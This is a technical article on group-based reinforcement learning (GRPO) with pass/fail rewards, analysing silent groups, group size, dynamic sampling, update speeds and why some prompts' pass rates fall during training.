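*Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) estimates pass rates from only four answers per prompt to choose which prompts to train on. Instead of k/n, it uses the Jeffreys estimate, (k + ½)/(n + 1), which is the Beta formula for an expected pass rate with α and β both at 0.5. For a prompt with 0 of 4 answers correct, this gives a pass rate of 0.1 instead of 0, which lowers the predicted chance that the next group of eight is all wrong from 100% to 43%. The correction had a small effect on training. Without it, final accuracy was 0.4 percentage points lower on maths and 0.3 lower on logic puzzles.

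### Can small groups create peaks by themselves?

If pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance that all eight sampled answers pass, p^8, averages 1/9 across prompts. The chance that all eight fail, (1 − p)^8, also averages 1/9. About 11% of prompts therefore have a measured pass rate of 0 and another 11% have a measured rate of 1, although almost no prompt has a true pass rate that extreme. But the other seven possible counts also get 1/9 of prompts each, so the histogram is flat, with no peaks at 0 and 1.

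If the true pass rates have a single peak, the expected histogram of counts also has a single peak, whatever the group size, because binomial sampling smooths a distribution without adding peaks. Sampling can still move peaks. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.9, the observed fractions would peak at 1, and true peaks at 0.1 and 0.9 would show up at 0 and 1. Two clear peaks in the fractions from many prompts, all with the same group size, are therefore good evidence that the true pass rates are split, but poor evidence that the model always fails one set of prompts and always solves another.

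The next table shows how many groups are silent for several spreads of pass rates.

| True pass rates | Prompts within 0.1 of either end | Silent at G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2), one peak at 0.5 | 6% | 29% | 11% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Flat | 20% | 40% | 22% | 12% | 3% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), peaks at both ends | 41% | 55% | 39% | 28% | 14% |

With G sampled answers per prompt, the bar at each endpoint holds roughly as many prompts as have true pass rates within 1/(G + 1) of that endpoint. The rule is exact when true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With eight answers, the bar at 0 holds about as many prompts as have true pass rates below 0.11, and with two answers the threshold rises to about a third.

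Plotting software can also create a false gap. If it sorts the pass rates from groups of eight answers into ten bars of equal width, one of the two middle bars is always empty, because the only multiple of 1/8 between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.5. Evenly spread pass rates then look like two clusters. A histogram with one bar for each possible count of correct answers avoids the problem.

### Big-Math in groups of 4 to 64

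Big-Math has 64 recorded attempts per problem, enough to show what smaller groups would have looked like. Bay and Yearick calculated the share of silent groups both by putting each problem's observed solve rate into the formula and by drawing smaller groups from the recorded attempts.

| Group size G | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |
| Recorded attempts | 59% | 43% | 30% | – | 11% |

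The last figure in the second row is the share of problems with 0 or 64 successes, because a group of 64 includes every answer recorded for a problem.

The two rows differ because the formula treats k/64 as the true pass rate. For a problem solved once in 64 attempts, it gives a group of 64 a 36% chance of being silent. For a problem never solved, it gives a 100% chance, even though the next 64 attempts might include a success. These errors don't cancel out because the function p^G + (1 − p)^G curves upwards, so noise in the estimate of p raises the function's average.

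The subsampled figures are better estimates of the silent-group rate than the formula's. If the attempts are independent, groups drawn without replacement from the record have the correct rate on average. The formula is about right for small groups, but at G = 64 its figure is 50% too high. Bay and Yearick treat the subsampling as a check on the formula, and attribute the gap between the two to the limited pool of attempts.

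In the second row, most of the endpoint peaks come from small groups. The share of problems with a pass rate of 0 or 1 falls from 43% with eight answers to 11% with 64. About three quarters of the groups of eight that were all correct or all wrong therefore come from problems that the model both solved and failed within 64 attempts. Most of these problems are still fairly easy or fairly hard for the model.

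On this dataset, silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, become only slowly less common with larger group sizes G. In the recorded attempts, going from 8 to 16 answers makes them about 30% less common, whereas for a single prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 it makes them less than half as common. As G grows, the remaining silent groups come increasingly from problems with pass rates very close to 0 or 1.

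### Two answers per prompt

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme split in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

Their general argument uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of an upward-curving function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Applied to p^G + (1 − p)^G, it means that prompts with varied pass rates produce at least as many silent groups as prompts that all share the average pass rate. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.1 and half 0.9, for example, 43% of groups of eight are silent. If every prompt has the average pass rate, 0.5, the figure is 0.8%. For groups of two, the difference has an exact size:

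average silent-group rate = 1 − 2μ(1 − μ) + 2 × (variance of the pass rates)

where μ is the average pass rate. The argument is correct, and it explains why a team can't predict silence from average success alone.

The measured pass rates need more careful interpretation. At the start of a run with G = 2, Nie and colleagues found 57.5% of prompts at a pass rate of 0 and 22.5% at 1. They describe these as prompts that the model never or always answers correctly. They give a silent-group rate of 0.90, compared with 0.56 if every prompt had the average pass rate of 0.325.

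These shares appear to rest on two answers per prompt. The appendix traces them to the log of a run with groups of two, and the arithmetic fits. With two answers, the remaining 20% of prompts must have one success each, so the average is 0.225 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.325, exactly the stated figure. The 0.90 comes from putting the observed fractions into p² + (1 − p)², which gives 1 for the 80% of prompts at the ends and 0.5 for the rest:

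0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90

A group with one right and one wrong answer is mixed, so 80% of groups were actually silent. This is the same substitution that raises the values in the formula row for Big-Math, and it causes a larger error with two answers than with 64. Jensen's inequality still holds by a wide margin, at 80% against 56%. The sample may also be small, since all three shares are multiples of 2.5% and could have come from as few as 40 groups.

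We can correct for the sampling noise with the Beta model. If 20% of groups of two are mixed, the average of 2p(1 − p) is 0.20, so the average within-prompt variance, p(1 − p), is 0.10. The pooled variance is 0.325 × 0.675, or 0.219, which leaves 0.119 for differences between prompts, about 54% of the total. For a Beta distribution, this share equals 1/(α + β + 1), so α + β is about 0.84. A mean of 0.325 then gives α ≈ 0.27 and β ≈ 0.57.

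Both parameters are below 1, so the estimated distribution of pass rates has a peak at each end. The curve puts 43% of prompts below a pass rate of 0.1 and 11% above 0.9, which together is just over half of all prompts. By comparison, 80% of prompts have a two-answer fraction of exactly 0 or 1.

Nie and colleagues also logged 800 groups of four answers over the 200 steps of another run, which allows a partial test of the correction. The table compares those groups with three predictions from the two-answer data.

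| | All wrong | All right | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt at 0.325 | 20.8% | 1.1% | 21.9% |
| Observed fractions taken as true pass rates | 58.8% | 23.8% | 82.5% |
| Beta(0.27, 0.57) | 48.3% | 15.4% | 63.6% |
| Logged at G = 4 | 54.75% | 14.5% | 69.25% |

The Beta curve comes closest overall, although it underpredicts the share of all-wrong groups by about six points. The comparison is loose because the two-answer data come from the start of a run that used a different advantage formula, while the four-answer log covers a whole run in which the model was changing. The mean and the mixed share also fully determine the curve's two parameters, so the two-answer data can't show whether a Beta curve is the right shape.

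The model's test scores before training also give reason to doubt that it "never" solved 57.5% of the prompts. It scored 25.5% on the full GSM8K test set with one greedy answer per question (always choosing the most likely token). But on 200 questions, with sampled answers of up to 512 tokens, it averaged 81.4% per attempt and solved 94% within ten attempts. Training allowed only 256 tokens. Many early failures may therefore have been answers that ran out of space or missed the required format, rather than problems beyond the model's ability.

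### What silence costs

Silent groups take as long to generate as other groups but provide no learning signal in GRPO. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that 30% to 99% of the groups in a batch were silent, and that generating answers took about half the time of each training step. Ellison and colleagues used groups of eight and drew prompts at random, and 47% to 63% of their groups were silent, depending on the model and the task.

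Besides using a larger group, one remedy is to stop comparing answers with the group average. Nie and colleagues tested a fixed-reference advantage called Sign, which gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, so even an all-wrong group updates the model. Training makes the sampled wrong answers less probable, which shifts probability to other answers, including correct ones if the model has any chance of producing them. They compared Sign with a method they call DrGRPO, but it still divides by the standard deviation, so it works like ordinary GRPO here. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set after 200 steps.

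| Advantage | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to the group average | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Fixed reference | 73.8% | 85.8% |

Fewer silent groups probably explain only part of these very large gains. Under the Beta curve above, going from four answers to eight raises the initial share of mixed groups from 36% to 49%. That increase could compound as the model learns, but the runs with G = 8 also used a shorter answer limit and accumulated gradients over more answers before each update. The size of the gain also depends on the evaluation method. Fixed-reference training at G = 4 raised greedy accuracy by 48 points, but with sampled answers of up to 512 tokens, it raised success on a single attempt by only about 12 points, from 81.4% to 93.2%.

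The fixed reference lost its advantage on MATH-500, a harder set of problems. Nie and colleagues' models trained with G = 8 averaged 29.3% there with the fixed reference and 32.3% with the group-average method. Le and colleagues also gained little from a similar method, which kept GRPO for mixed groups and used +1 or −1 only when a group's answers were all right or all wrong. Its average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 46.9%, against 46.8% for GRPO alone.

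Their own method, RL-ZVP, did better, at 49.9%. It also rewards all-right groups and penalizes all-wrong ones, but it varies each token's advantage with its entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about what token to write next. High-entropy tokens get the largest rewards in all-right groups and the smallest penalties in all-wrong ones. The smaller penalties are meant to keep the model from abandoning lines of reasoning it was only exploring. Across six benchmarks, RL-ZVP beat GRPO by an average of 2.8 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points with an 8-billion-parameter model.

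Later, *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained models on silent groups alone and reports that a different estimate of which tokens were correct gave an average gain of 3.2% over RL-ZVP. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to its training setup for two small models. Scores on text tasks rose from 25.2 to 29.0 for one and from 45.3 to 47.5 for the other, but the rest of the setup may have contributed to those gains.

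### When the log has no endpoints

Dynamic sampling replaces silent groups. If a share s of groups is silent and each replacement comes from a fresh prompt, the trainer has to generate about 1/(1 − s) groups for every one it keeps, which is 1.8 groups at 44% silence and 50 at 98%. Le and colleagues saw roughly 98% silence when an 8-billion-parameter model began on a difficult dataset and solved about 2% of the problems in each batch. Dynamic sampling made only 32 updates from 827,392 answers. Ordinary GRPO made 1,056 updates from 540,672 answers, even though many of its groups contributed nothing.

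Dynamic sampling takes less extra compute when fewer groups have answers that all receive the same reward. Ellison and colleagues generated 1.48 times as many groups with dynamic sampling as without it. Their version redraws answers to the same prompt and stops after four extra groups. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured 212 seconds per training step for DAPO, which includes dynamic sampling, and 122 seconds for GRPO.

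Dynamic sampling changes the histogram in the opposite direction from small groups. Both endpoint bars disappear from a log of the final batch, and the remaining bars may show little trace of the split. With Beta(0.5, 0.5) pass rates and groups of eight, each endpoint bar holds 19.6% of prompts before filtering and the middle bar holds 7.5%, a ratio of 2.6. After filtering, the outermost bars, for one and seven successes, each hold 17% of the remaining prompts and the middle bar holds 12%, a ratio of 1.4.

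The fractions in the kept groups are also biased towards the middle. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 produces a mixed group of eight about a third of the time, and the average fraction in those groups is 0.15. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 stays in the batch only if at least one of its eight answers is correct. Pass rates estimated from filtered groups will therefore be much too high for the hardest prompts and too low for the easiest.

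Filtering also shifts the average reward. Hecate0821 (2025), in *[trainer] feat*, a proposed change to the training library verl, warns that rewards logged after filtering can be artificially low, because the filter removes groups in which every answer passed. In the four-answer log of Nie and colleagues, filtering would instead have raised the average, because all-wrong groups outnumbered all-right ones by nearly four to one. Hecate0821 proposes logging rewards both before and after the filter, which would show the bias in either direction.

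NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to another training library, describes a separate metric, filtered_reward, for the average reward over kept groups. The library also logs how many rounds of generation it took to fill the batch. If that number rises while the prompts and settings stay the same, silent groups are probably becoming more common, even though the final batch contains none.

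Filtering doesn't prevent warnings that are triggered by two peaks in pooled rewards. Every kept group of eight has at least one pass and one failure, so 25 whole groups contain at least 25 of each, more than the 15 needed to trigger rlwatch's warning on a list of 200 rewards. Filtered batches could therefore have no endpoint peaks in their pass fractions and still trigger the warning every time.

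Some methods filter prompts before the model answers them, which avoids generating groups of answers that would be discarded. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model to predict each prompt's success rate and kept prompts with predicted rates between 0.2 and 0.8. Their training steps took 126 seconds, close to GRPO's 122. But the model never answers the rejected prompts, so a team can't recover their pass fractions by logging before and after the filter. To see the whole distribution, the team has to sample some prompts at random, without the filter, and record their counts separately.

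## How does training move one prompt's pass rate?

Under GRPO, a prompt's pass rate usually changes slowly near 0 and 1 and much faster in between. Many prompts can therefore be near 0 or 1 at any moment in a healthy run, which adds to the peaks that differences in prompt difficulty already produce. This added effect is temporary, because prompts that keep improving eventually move away from 0 for good.

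### The size of one update

Each answer has a score vector, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. For one prompt, GRPO multiplies the score vector sᵢ of each answer by its advantage Aᵢ and averages over the group:

g = (1/G) × (sum of Aᵢsᵢ)

Bay and Yearick prove that with 0/1 rewards and a mixed group, this equals

g = σ × (s̄₊ − s̄₋), where σ = √(k(G − k))/G

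Here s̄₊ is the average score vector of the k right answers, s̄₋ is the average for the wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The proof takes three steps. The mean reward is k/G, so each right answer has an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ) and each wrong answer has −k/(Gσ). The right answers' score vectors add up to k × s̄₊, and the wrong answers' add up to (G − k) × s̄₋. Substituting these into the first formula gives

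g = k(G − k)/(G²σ) × (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Since k(G − k)/G² is σ², the multiplier is σ²/σ, or σ.

The difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ sets the direction of the update, towards what the right answers have in common and away from what the wrong ones have in common. The multiplier σ measures how much the rewards disagree. It is 0.5 for an even split and 0 for a silent group. (The length of the update also depends on how different the right and wrong answers are, so σ alone determines it only if that difference has a constant length.)

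In the hiking problem, two of the eight answers were right, so σ is 0.433, or 87% of its maximum. If only one were right, σ would be 0.331, or 66% of its maximum. That one answer would get a very large advantage, but the overall update would be weaker than if half the answers were right.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so its multiplier is σ². When one answer in eight is right, σ² is 44% of its maximum, so Dr. GRPO weakens updates from lopsided groups more than GRPO does. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, had already written both updates in this form and credited the GRPO version to earlier work. Bay and Yearick add an analysis of what this form implies for the small groups that trainers use.

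### From updates to speeds

How fast p changes depends on the size of the update and on how the parameters affect p. In the simplest model, each prompt has a single parameter, its logit θ = ln(p/(1 − p)). The score is then 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. These scores always differ by 1, so a GRPO step raises θ by the learning rate times σ.

In a very large group, k/G is close to p and σ is close to √(p(1 − p)). A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two factors gives the speed of p under GRPO, up to the learning rate:

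dp/dt = √(p(1 − p)) × p(1 − p) = (p(1 − p))^(3/2)

This treats training as a continuous flow instead of separate steps. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes the same approximation for GRPO and finds it accurate when the learning rate is small.

Plain policy gradient performs gradient ascent on p. It raises θ at a rate of p(1 − p), as Dr. GRPO does in large groups, so p rises at a rate of (p(1 − p))². Natural gradient measures step size by the change in the model's output probabilities rather than in its parameters. This cancels the factor p(1 − p) in θ's rate, so θ rises at a constant rate and p rises at a rate of p(1 − p).

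The time needed to cross an interval is the integral of 1/speed. If o stands for the odds p/(1 − p), the time to get from a pass rate of 0.5 to p is

- 2 ln(o) + o − 1/o for plain policy gradient
- 2(√o − 1/√o) for GRPO
- ln(o) for natural gradient

At p = 0.99 the odds are 99, so GRPO takes 2 × (9.95 − 0.10), or 19.7 units of time, to get there from p = 0.5. By symmetry, going from 0.01 to 0.99 takes twice as long.

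| Update | Speed of p | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 0.99 | Share of time from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | (p(1 − p))² | 94.9 | 26.6 | 94.9 | 12% |
| GRPO | (p(1 − p))^(3/2) | 14.4 | 10.7 | 14.4 | 27% |
| Natural gradient | p(1 − p) | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 48% |

The shares of time are more informative than the totals, because the totals change with the learning rate. If the pass rate changed at a constant speed, it would be between 0.1 and 0.9 for 82% of the total time.

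### How far do these speeds apply?

Small groups make GRPO even slower when the pass rate is near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a pass rate of 0.05, the average update from groups of eight is only 54% as large as in the large-group limit, mostly because so many groups have identical rewards and produce no update. At 0.5 it is 93% as large. If we integrate the exact average update for groups of eight, moving from 0.01 to 0.99 takes about 87 units instead of 39, and the share of that time spent between 0.1 and 0.9 falls from 27% to 15%. Groups of eight slow Dr. GRPO by the same factor at every pass rate, so its share stays at 12%.

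Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, show that for any model, the gradient of a prompt's pass rate p is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average score vectors of right and wrong answers. The factor p(1 − p), which slows learning in the one-logit model when p is near 0 or 1, is therefore also present in language models with billions of parameters. However, the difference between the score vectors can change during training, so the exact exponents from the one-logit model needn't hold.

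The exponents also depend on what limits each step. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) analyse an idealized update that maximizes the average advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the previous step's model. Without division by the standard deviation, p moves at a speed proportional to p(1 − p), as with natural gradient. With GRPO's division, the speed is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), and the share of time p spends between 0.1 and 0.9 rises to 68%. Movement is still slower near 0 and 1 than in the middle, but this version of GRPO would add much less to the peaks.

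The optimizer also affects the size of each update. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that AdamW, a widely used optimizer, makes GRPO-style training largely insensitive to the scale of the rewards. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running measure of that parameter's recent gradients. It therefore partly compensates when most of a batch produces weak updates, but prompts with mixed groups still have more influence than prompts with lopsided ones.

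When a prompt's pass rate p is near one, GRPO's steps can also be too large. Suk and Duan derive a safe step size proportional to 1 − p, whereas GRPO's steps shrink more slowly, in proportion to √(p(1 − p)). Relative to the safe size, GRPO's steps are about three times as large at a pass rate of 0.9 as at 0.5, and about ten times as large at 0.99. Suk and Duan suggest that these oversized steps may explain why training sometimes stalls below 100%. If so, the steps would keep some prompts out of the upper peak.

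### A snapshot of prompts at different stages

The chance of finding a prompt in some range of pass rates is proportional to the time it spends there. If prompts were spread evenly over the time it takes to go from a pass rate of 0.01 to 0.99 under large-group GRPO, a snapshot would show 36% of them below 0.1, 27% between 0.1 and 0.9, and 36% above 0.9. All of them would be improving without any exploit.

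The histogram of pass rates can have two peaks only if the prompts are at different stages. If they all started at a pass rate of 0.01 and moved at the same speed, the histogram would have one peak that moved from left to right. But pass rates are usually already spread out when training starts.

Natural gradient gives the simplest example of how the peaks change over time, because in the one-logit model it adds the same amount to every prompt's log-odds. Suppose the log-odds start as the earlier bell curve with an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 3, which puts 61% of prompts below a pass rate of 0.1 and 4% above 0.9. Training moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. The pass rates still have two peaks throughout the move to an average of 3, where those shares are 4% and 61%. When the average reaches 6, 0.3% of prompts are below 0.1, 90% are above 0.9, and only the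 peak near one remains.

The lower peak can still be there when a training run ends. Under large-group GRPO, the pass rate takes 43 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.01, slightly longer than it takes to rise from 0.01 to 0.99. With groups of eight, the first rise takes about four times as long as the second. A pass rate of exactly zero never changes under these equations.

Heckel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to combine given numbers into an equation with a target result, and sampled 16 answers per prompt. Early in training, most observed pass fractions were close to zero. This concentration near zero disappeared slowly, and after 220 steps many prompts still had very low fractions, although the average test score had risen from 0.025 to well above 0.7.

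GRPO levelled off at about 0.74 on this task. Three methods that give more weight to prompts with low pass rates kept improving to about 0.80, which suggests that slow learning on those prompts limited GRPO. But these methods also learn from groups in which every answer is wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed. When Heckel and colleagues removed that feature from one of the methods, it did worse but still beat GRPO.

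The choice of weights made little difference for models that started with higher success rates. Llama-3.2-3B began at 0.38 on MATH and finished between 0.53 and 0.56 with every method. By step 90, very few prompts had a low but nonzero fraction of correct answers. Prompts with no correct answers in 16 samples may have had pass rates too low for reweighting to help much.

### A simulation of 6,000 prompts

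Bay and Yearick tested their formulas on 6,000 simulated prompts, each with its own logit and a starting pass rate drawn from the Big-Math distribution. Training lasted 150 steps with groups of eight. The silent share rose towards one as more prompts had all eight answers correct. The pass-rate distribution began with two peaks and ended with nearly all prompts near one.

The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Dynamic sampling raised this average fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Bay and Yearick attribute the gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO to GRPO's relatively larger updates when the pass rate is near 0 or 1. The overall size of the updates could also explain part of the gap. At the same learning rate, a Dr. GRPO update is at most half as large as a GRPO update from the same group, because σ is never above 0.5.

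Hard prompts may also improve less in real training than they did in the simulation. In Big-Math, 4.0% of the problems had no successes in 64 attempts, which is about 16% of the hardest quarter. If those prompts had started with a pass rate of exactly zero, they would have stayed there, and the quarter's average could not have risen above about 0.84. The simulation must therefore have started them slightly above zero.

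The simulation's most important limitation is that it models 6,000 independent prompts rather than training a language model. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning on some prompts can lower the pass rates of others. In the model in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), for instance, a strategy grows according to its average success over all prompts. The simulation shows what the equations imply for isolated prompts, so it can't show that every prompt's pass rate will rise in a real run.

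*DAPO* recorded, during a real training run, the share of prompts for which all 32 sampled answers were correct. This share rose and then levelled off below one. Bay and Yearick's formula, which has one adjustable timescale, fits the curve fairly well (R² = 0.92). But a generic levelling-off curve with two adjustable parameters fits better (R² = 0.98), so the data are weak evidence for their account in particular.

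### When a penalty stops the rise

So far, nothing has held the model near its starting point. Some versions of GRPO subtract a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model before training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (ICML 2026), Mroueh (2025) works out where a prompt's pass rate settles with this penalty.

Mroueh assumes that each round of training finds the best possible model for the current advantages. With this kind of penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(A/β), where A is the answer's advantage, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Every right answer has the same advantage, as does every wrong one, and the two differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The odds of success are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by e raised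 to that difference over β. Taking logarithms gives a recurrence from one round to the next:

log-odds of pₙ = log-odds of p_ref + 1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁)))

Here p_ref is the reference model's pass rate and pₙ is the pass rate after round n. Mroueh adds a tiny constant under the square root to avoid division by zero. The pass rate stops changing at a fixed point, where pₙ equals pₙ₋₁. Because the last term is always positive, any fixed point is above p_ref. Training therefore raises the pass rate, but not necessarily to 1.

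The table shows where the recurrence settles for several starting pass rates and penalty strengths.

| Starting pass rate | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | about 1 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | about 1 | about 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

A fixed point clearly below one requires a strong penalty and a low enough starting pass rate. The starting rate must be below about 66% with β = 2, below about 26% with β = 1, and no more than about two in a billion with β = 0.1. So a strong penalty can leave many prompts at intermediate pass rates and weaken the upper peak, while a weak one has almost no such effect in this model.

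Even when a lower fixed point exists, the pass rate may not settle there. According to Mroueh, the recurrence converges to a fixed point p* from nearby if β exceeds |2p* − 1|/(2√(p*(1 − p*))). With β = 5 and a starting rate of 0.001, it oscillates instead. With β = 1 and a starting rate of 0.01, the pass rate exceeds 0.99 after the first round and then continues to one. Such jumps are unlikely in practice, because the recurrence assumes exact pass rates and complete optimization in each round. At a pass rate of 0.01, for example, 92% of groups of eight are silent.

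The penalty in Heckel and colleagues' analysis limits how far the model can move from its previous version at each step. Because this reference moves with the model, the penalty doesn't create a lower fixed point, and the log-odds can keep rising.

Mroueh also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for one epoch with β = 0.1 and groups of 16. Average success on the test questions, estimated from 50 answers each, rose from 21% to 37.5%. Among a few questions that Mroueh tracked individually, some quickly reached a pass rate of one and others oscillated, while those that started at zero barely moved. With β = 0.1, the recurrence takes practically every prompt with a nonzero starting rate to one, so the penalty doesn't explain why the average stopped at 37.5%. More likely reasons are that the training was short, didn't fully optimize the model in each round, and didn't include the test questions.

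## Why do some prompts fall toward zero while others rise?

If each prompt had its own parameters and training followed the exact gradient of its pass rate, no pass rate would fall. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves that each pass rate would then rise at a speed proportional to a variance, which can't be negative. Small groups could cause temporary dips, but the peak near zero would not keep growing. In some real runs that peak does grow, even with an accurate verifier. The most likely reason is that prompts share parameters, so an update that helps some prompts can harm others.

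### Prompts that share strategies

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* treats a model as a collection of solution strategies, each with a weight. To answer a prompt, the model picks a strategy at random according to the weights, and the strategy succeeds or fails. A prompt's pass rate is therefore the weighted average of the strategies' success rates on it.

Let f be a strategy's average success over all prompts. The strategy's advantage is f minus the model's current average success. With natural gradient, the logarithm of each strategy's weight grows at a rate equal to its advantage. Every strategy has the same average subtracted, so the subtraction cancels when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. After training time t, this leaves

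weight at time t ∝ starting weight × e^(t × f)

In the paper's simulations, GRPO passes through almost the same sets of weights at a different speed.

Suppose strategy A always solves 70% of the prompts and never solves the rest, while strategy B always solves the other 30% and none of A's. If the strategies start with equal weights, every prompt starts with a pass rate of 0.5. The weight of A at time t is 1/(1 + e^(−0.4t)), because the average success rates differ by 0.4.

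| Training time | Pass rate on A's prompts | Pass rate on B's prompts | Mean accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 tries | Silent groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 89% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 74% | 86% |

One peak at 0.5 has become two peaks near the ends, although every rewarded answer is correct. Mean accuracy improves throughout. B's prompts get worse because A works on more of the training set, and each update favours the strategy with the higher average. If the training set had equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, neither strategy would gain. If B's prompts made up 70%, A's prompts would be the ones to fall. (An exploit that works on many prompts could spread in the same way as A.)

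A pass rate can also rise and then fall. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* gives an example with four equally weighted strategies whose average success rates are 90%, 75%, 50% and 10%. The 75% strategy gains weight early because its success rate is above the average, but starts to lose weight once the 90% strategy has pushed the average above 75%. Its share rises from 25% to a peak of 31% at about time 2.8, then falls to 5% by time 20. A prompt that only this strategy can solve would follow the same path, so an early rise followed by a long decline isn't by itself evidence that something has gone wrong.

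### Can a model choose its strategy by prompt?

The example assumes that each strategy is the only way to solve some of the prompts. Under this assumption, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves that any update that raises mean accuracy must lower the pass rate of at least one prompt.

If each of B's prompts counts 7/3 times as much as each of A's, both strategies have the same weighted success. Moving weight between them then can't change the weighted total, so a gain on some prompts requires a loss on others. In general, a loss is unavoidable exactly when some set of positive importance weights gives every strategy the same weighted success. This can hold even when strategies sometimes solve each other's prompts. Two strategies that each solve their own prompts at least 90% of the time meet the condition if they solve each other's less than 45% of the time.

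The loss disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt, because switching to it lowers no pass rate. A strong all-round strategy can be enough even if it isn't the best everywhere. The paper gives an example with three strategies and three prompts:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 |
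| Prompt 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each strategy is the best on one prompt. But if a model that uses the first strategy 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time switches completely to the third, its pass rate stays at 0.96 on prompt 1, rises from 0.94 to 0.96 on prompt 2, and rises from 0.5 to 1 on prompt 3.

A more basic objection is that this model uses the same strategy weights for every prompt, whereas a language model's choice of strategy can depend on the prompt. If the language model could distinguish the prompts that A solves from those that B solves, it could learn to use each strategy on its own prompts, and every pass rate could rise to one. Sharing strategy weights should do the most harm when prompts look alike but need different strategies.

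Evidence from individual problems supports a weaker version of the shared-strategy account. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared two models trained with reinforcement learning, DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B, with the model they both started from. The starting model solved each of two problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. The results were similar in both halves of the attempts, with 53 and 52 successes on the first problem and none on the second, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

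Such collapses were uncommon across the model pairs that Yang studied. Hard problems improved on average, and only 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model had solved at least once dropped to no successes. On these problems, over 99% of the trained models' answers finished normally, and the answers to each problem converged on a single wrong one, which was often already the starting model's most common mistake. The trained models still failed most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

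Yang had removed problems that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set. DeepScaleR's losses on the remaining problems must therefore have come from training on other prompts, as the shared-strategy account predicts. But a loss on 2% to 3% of problems is far smaller than the 30% in the example, so it seems that either real strategies are much less exclusive or the strategy a model uses depends partly on the prompt.

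Some pass rates rise because the model finishes more answers before reaching the token limit. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR's starting model ran out of space on 30.6% of its answers and DeepScaleR on 12.2%, which explains part of the improvement at that limit. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the figures were 5.6% and 0.4%.

### Correct answers that a group misses

Small groups can make a model abandon approaches that work. GRPO directly reinforces only the correct answers that appear in a group, and a rare kind of correct answer often doesn't appear. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group misses it but still updates the model. If a prompt's pass rate is p and the rare kind has probability r, the chance with G answers is

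(1 − r)^G − (p − r)^G − (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that no answer is of the rare kind. The other two remove the silent groups, in which the answers are all correct but of common kinds, or all wrong. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 and a rare kind with a probability of 0.05, the formula gives:

| Group size G | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates without the rare kind | 45% | 71% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |

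Very small groups often produce no learning signal, and very large groups usually include the rare kind of response. The risk is greatest at the intermediate sizes that trainers commonly use.

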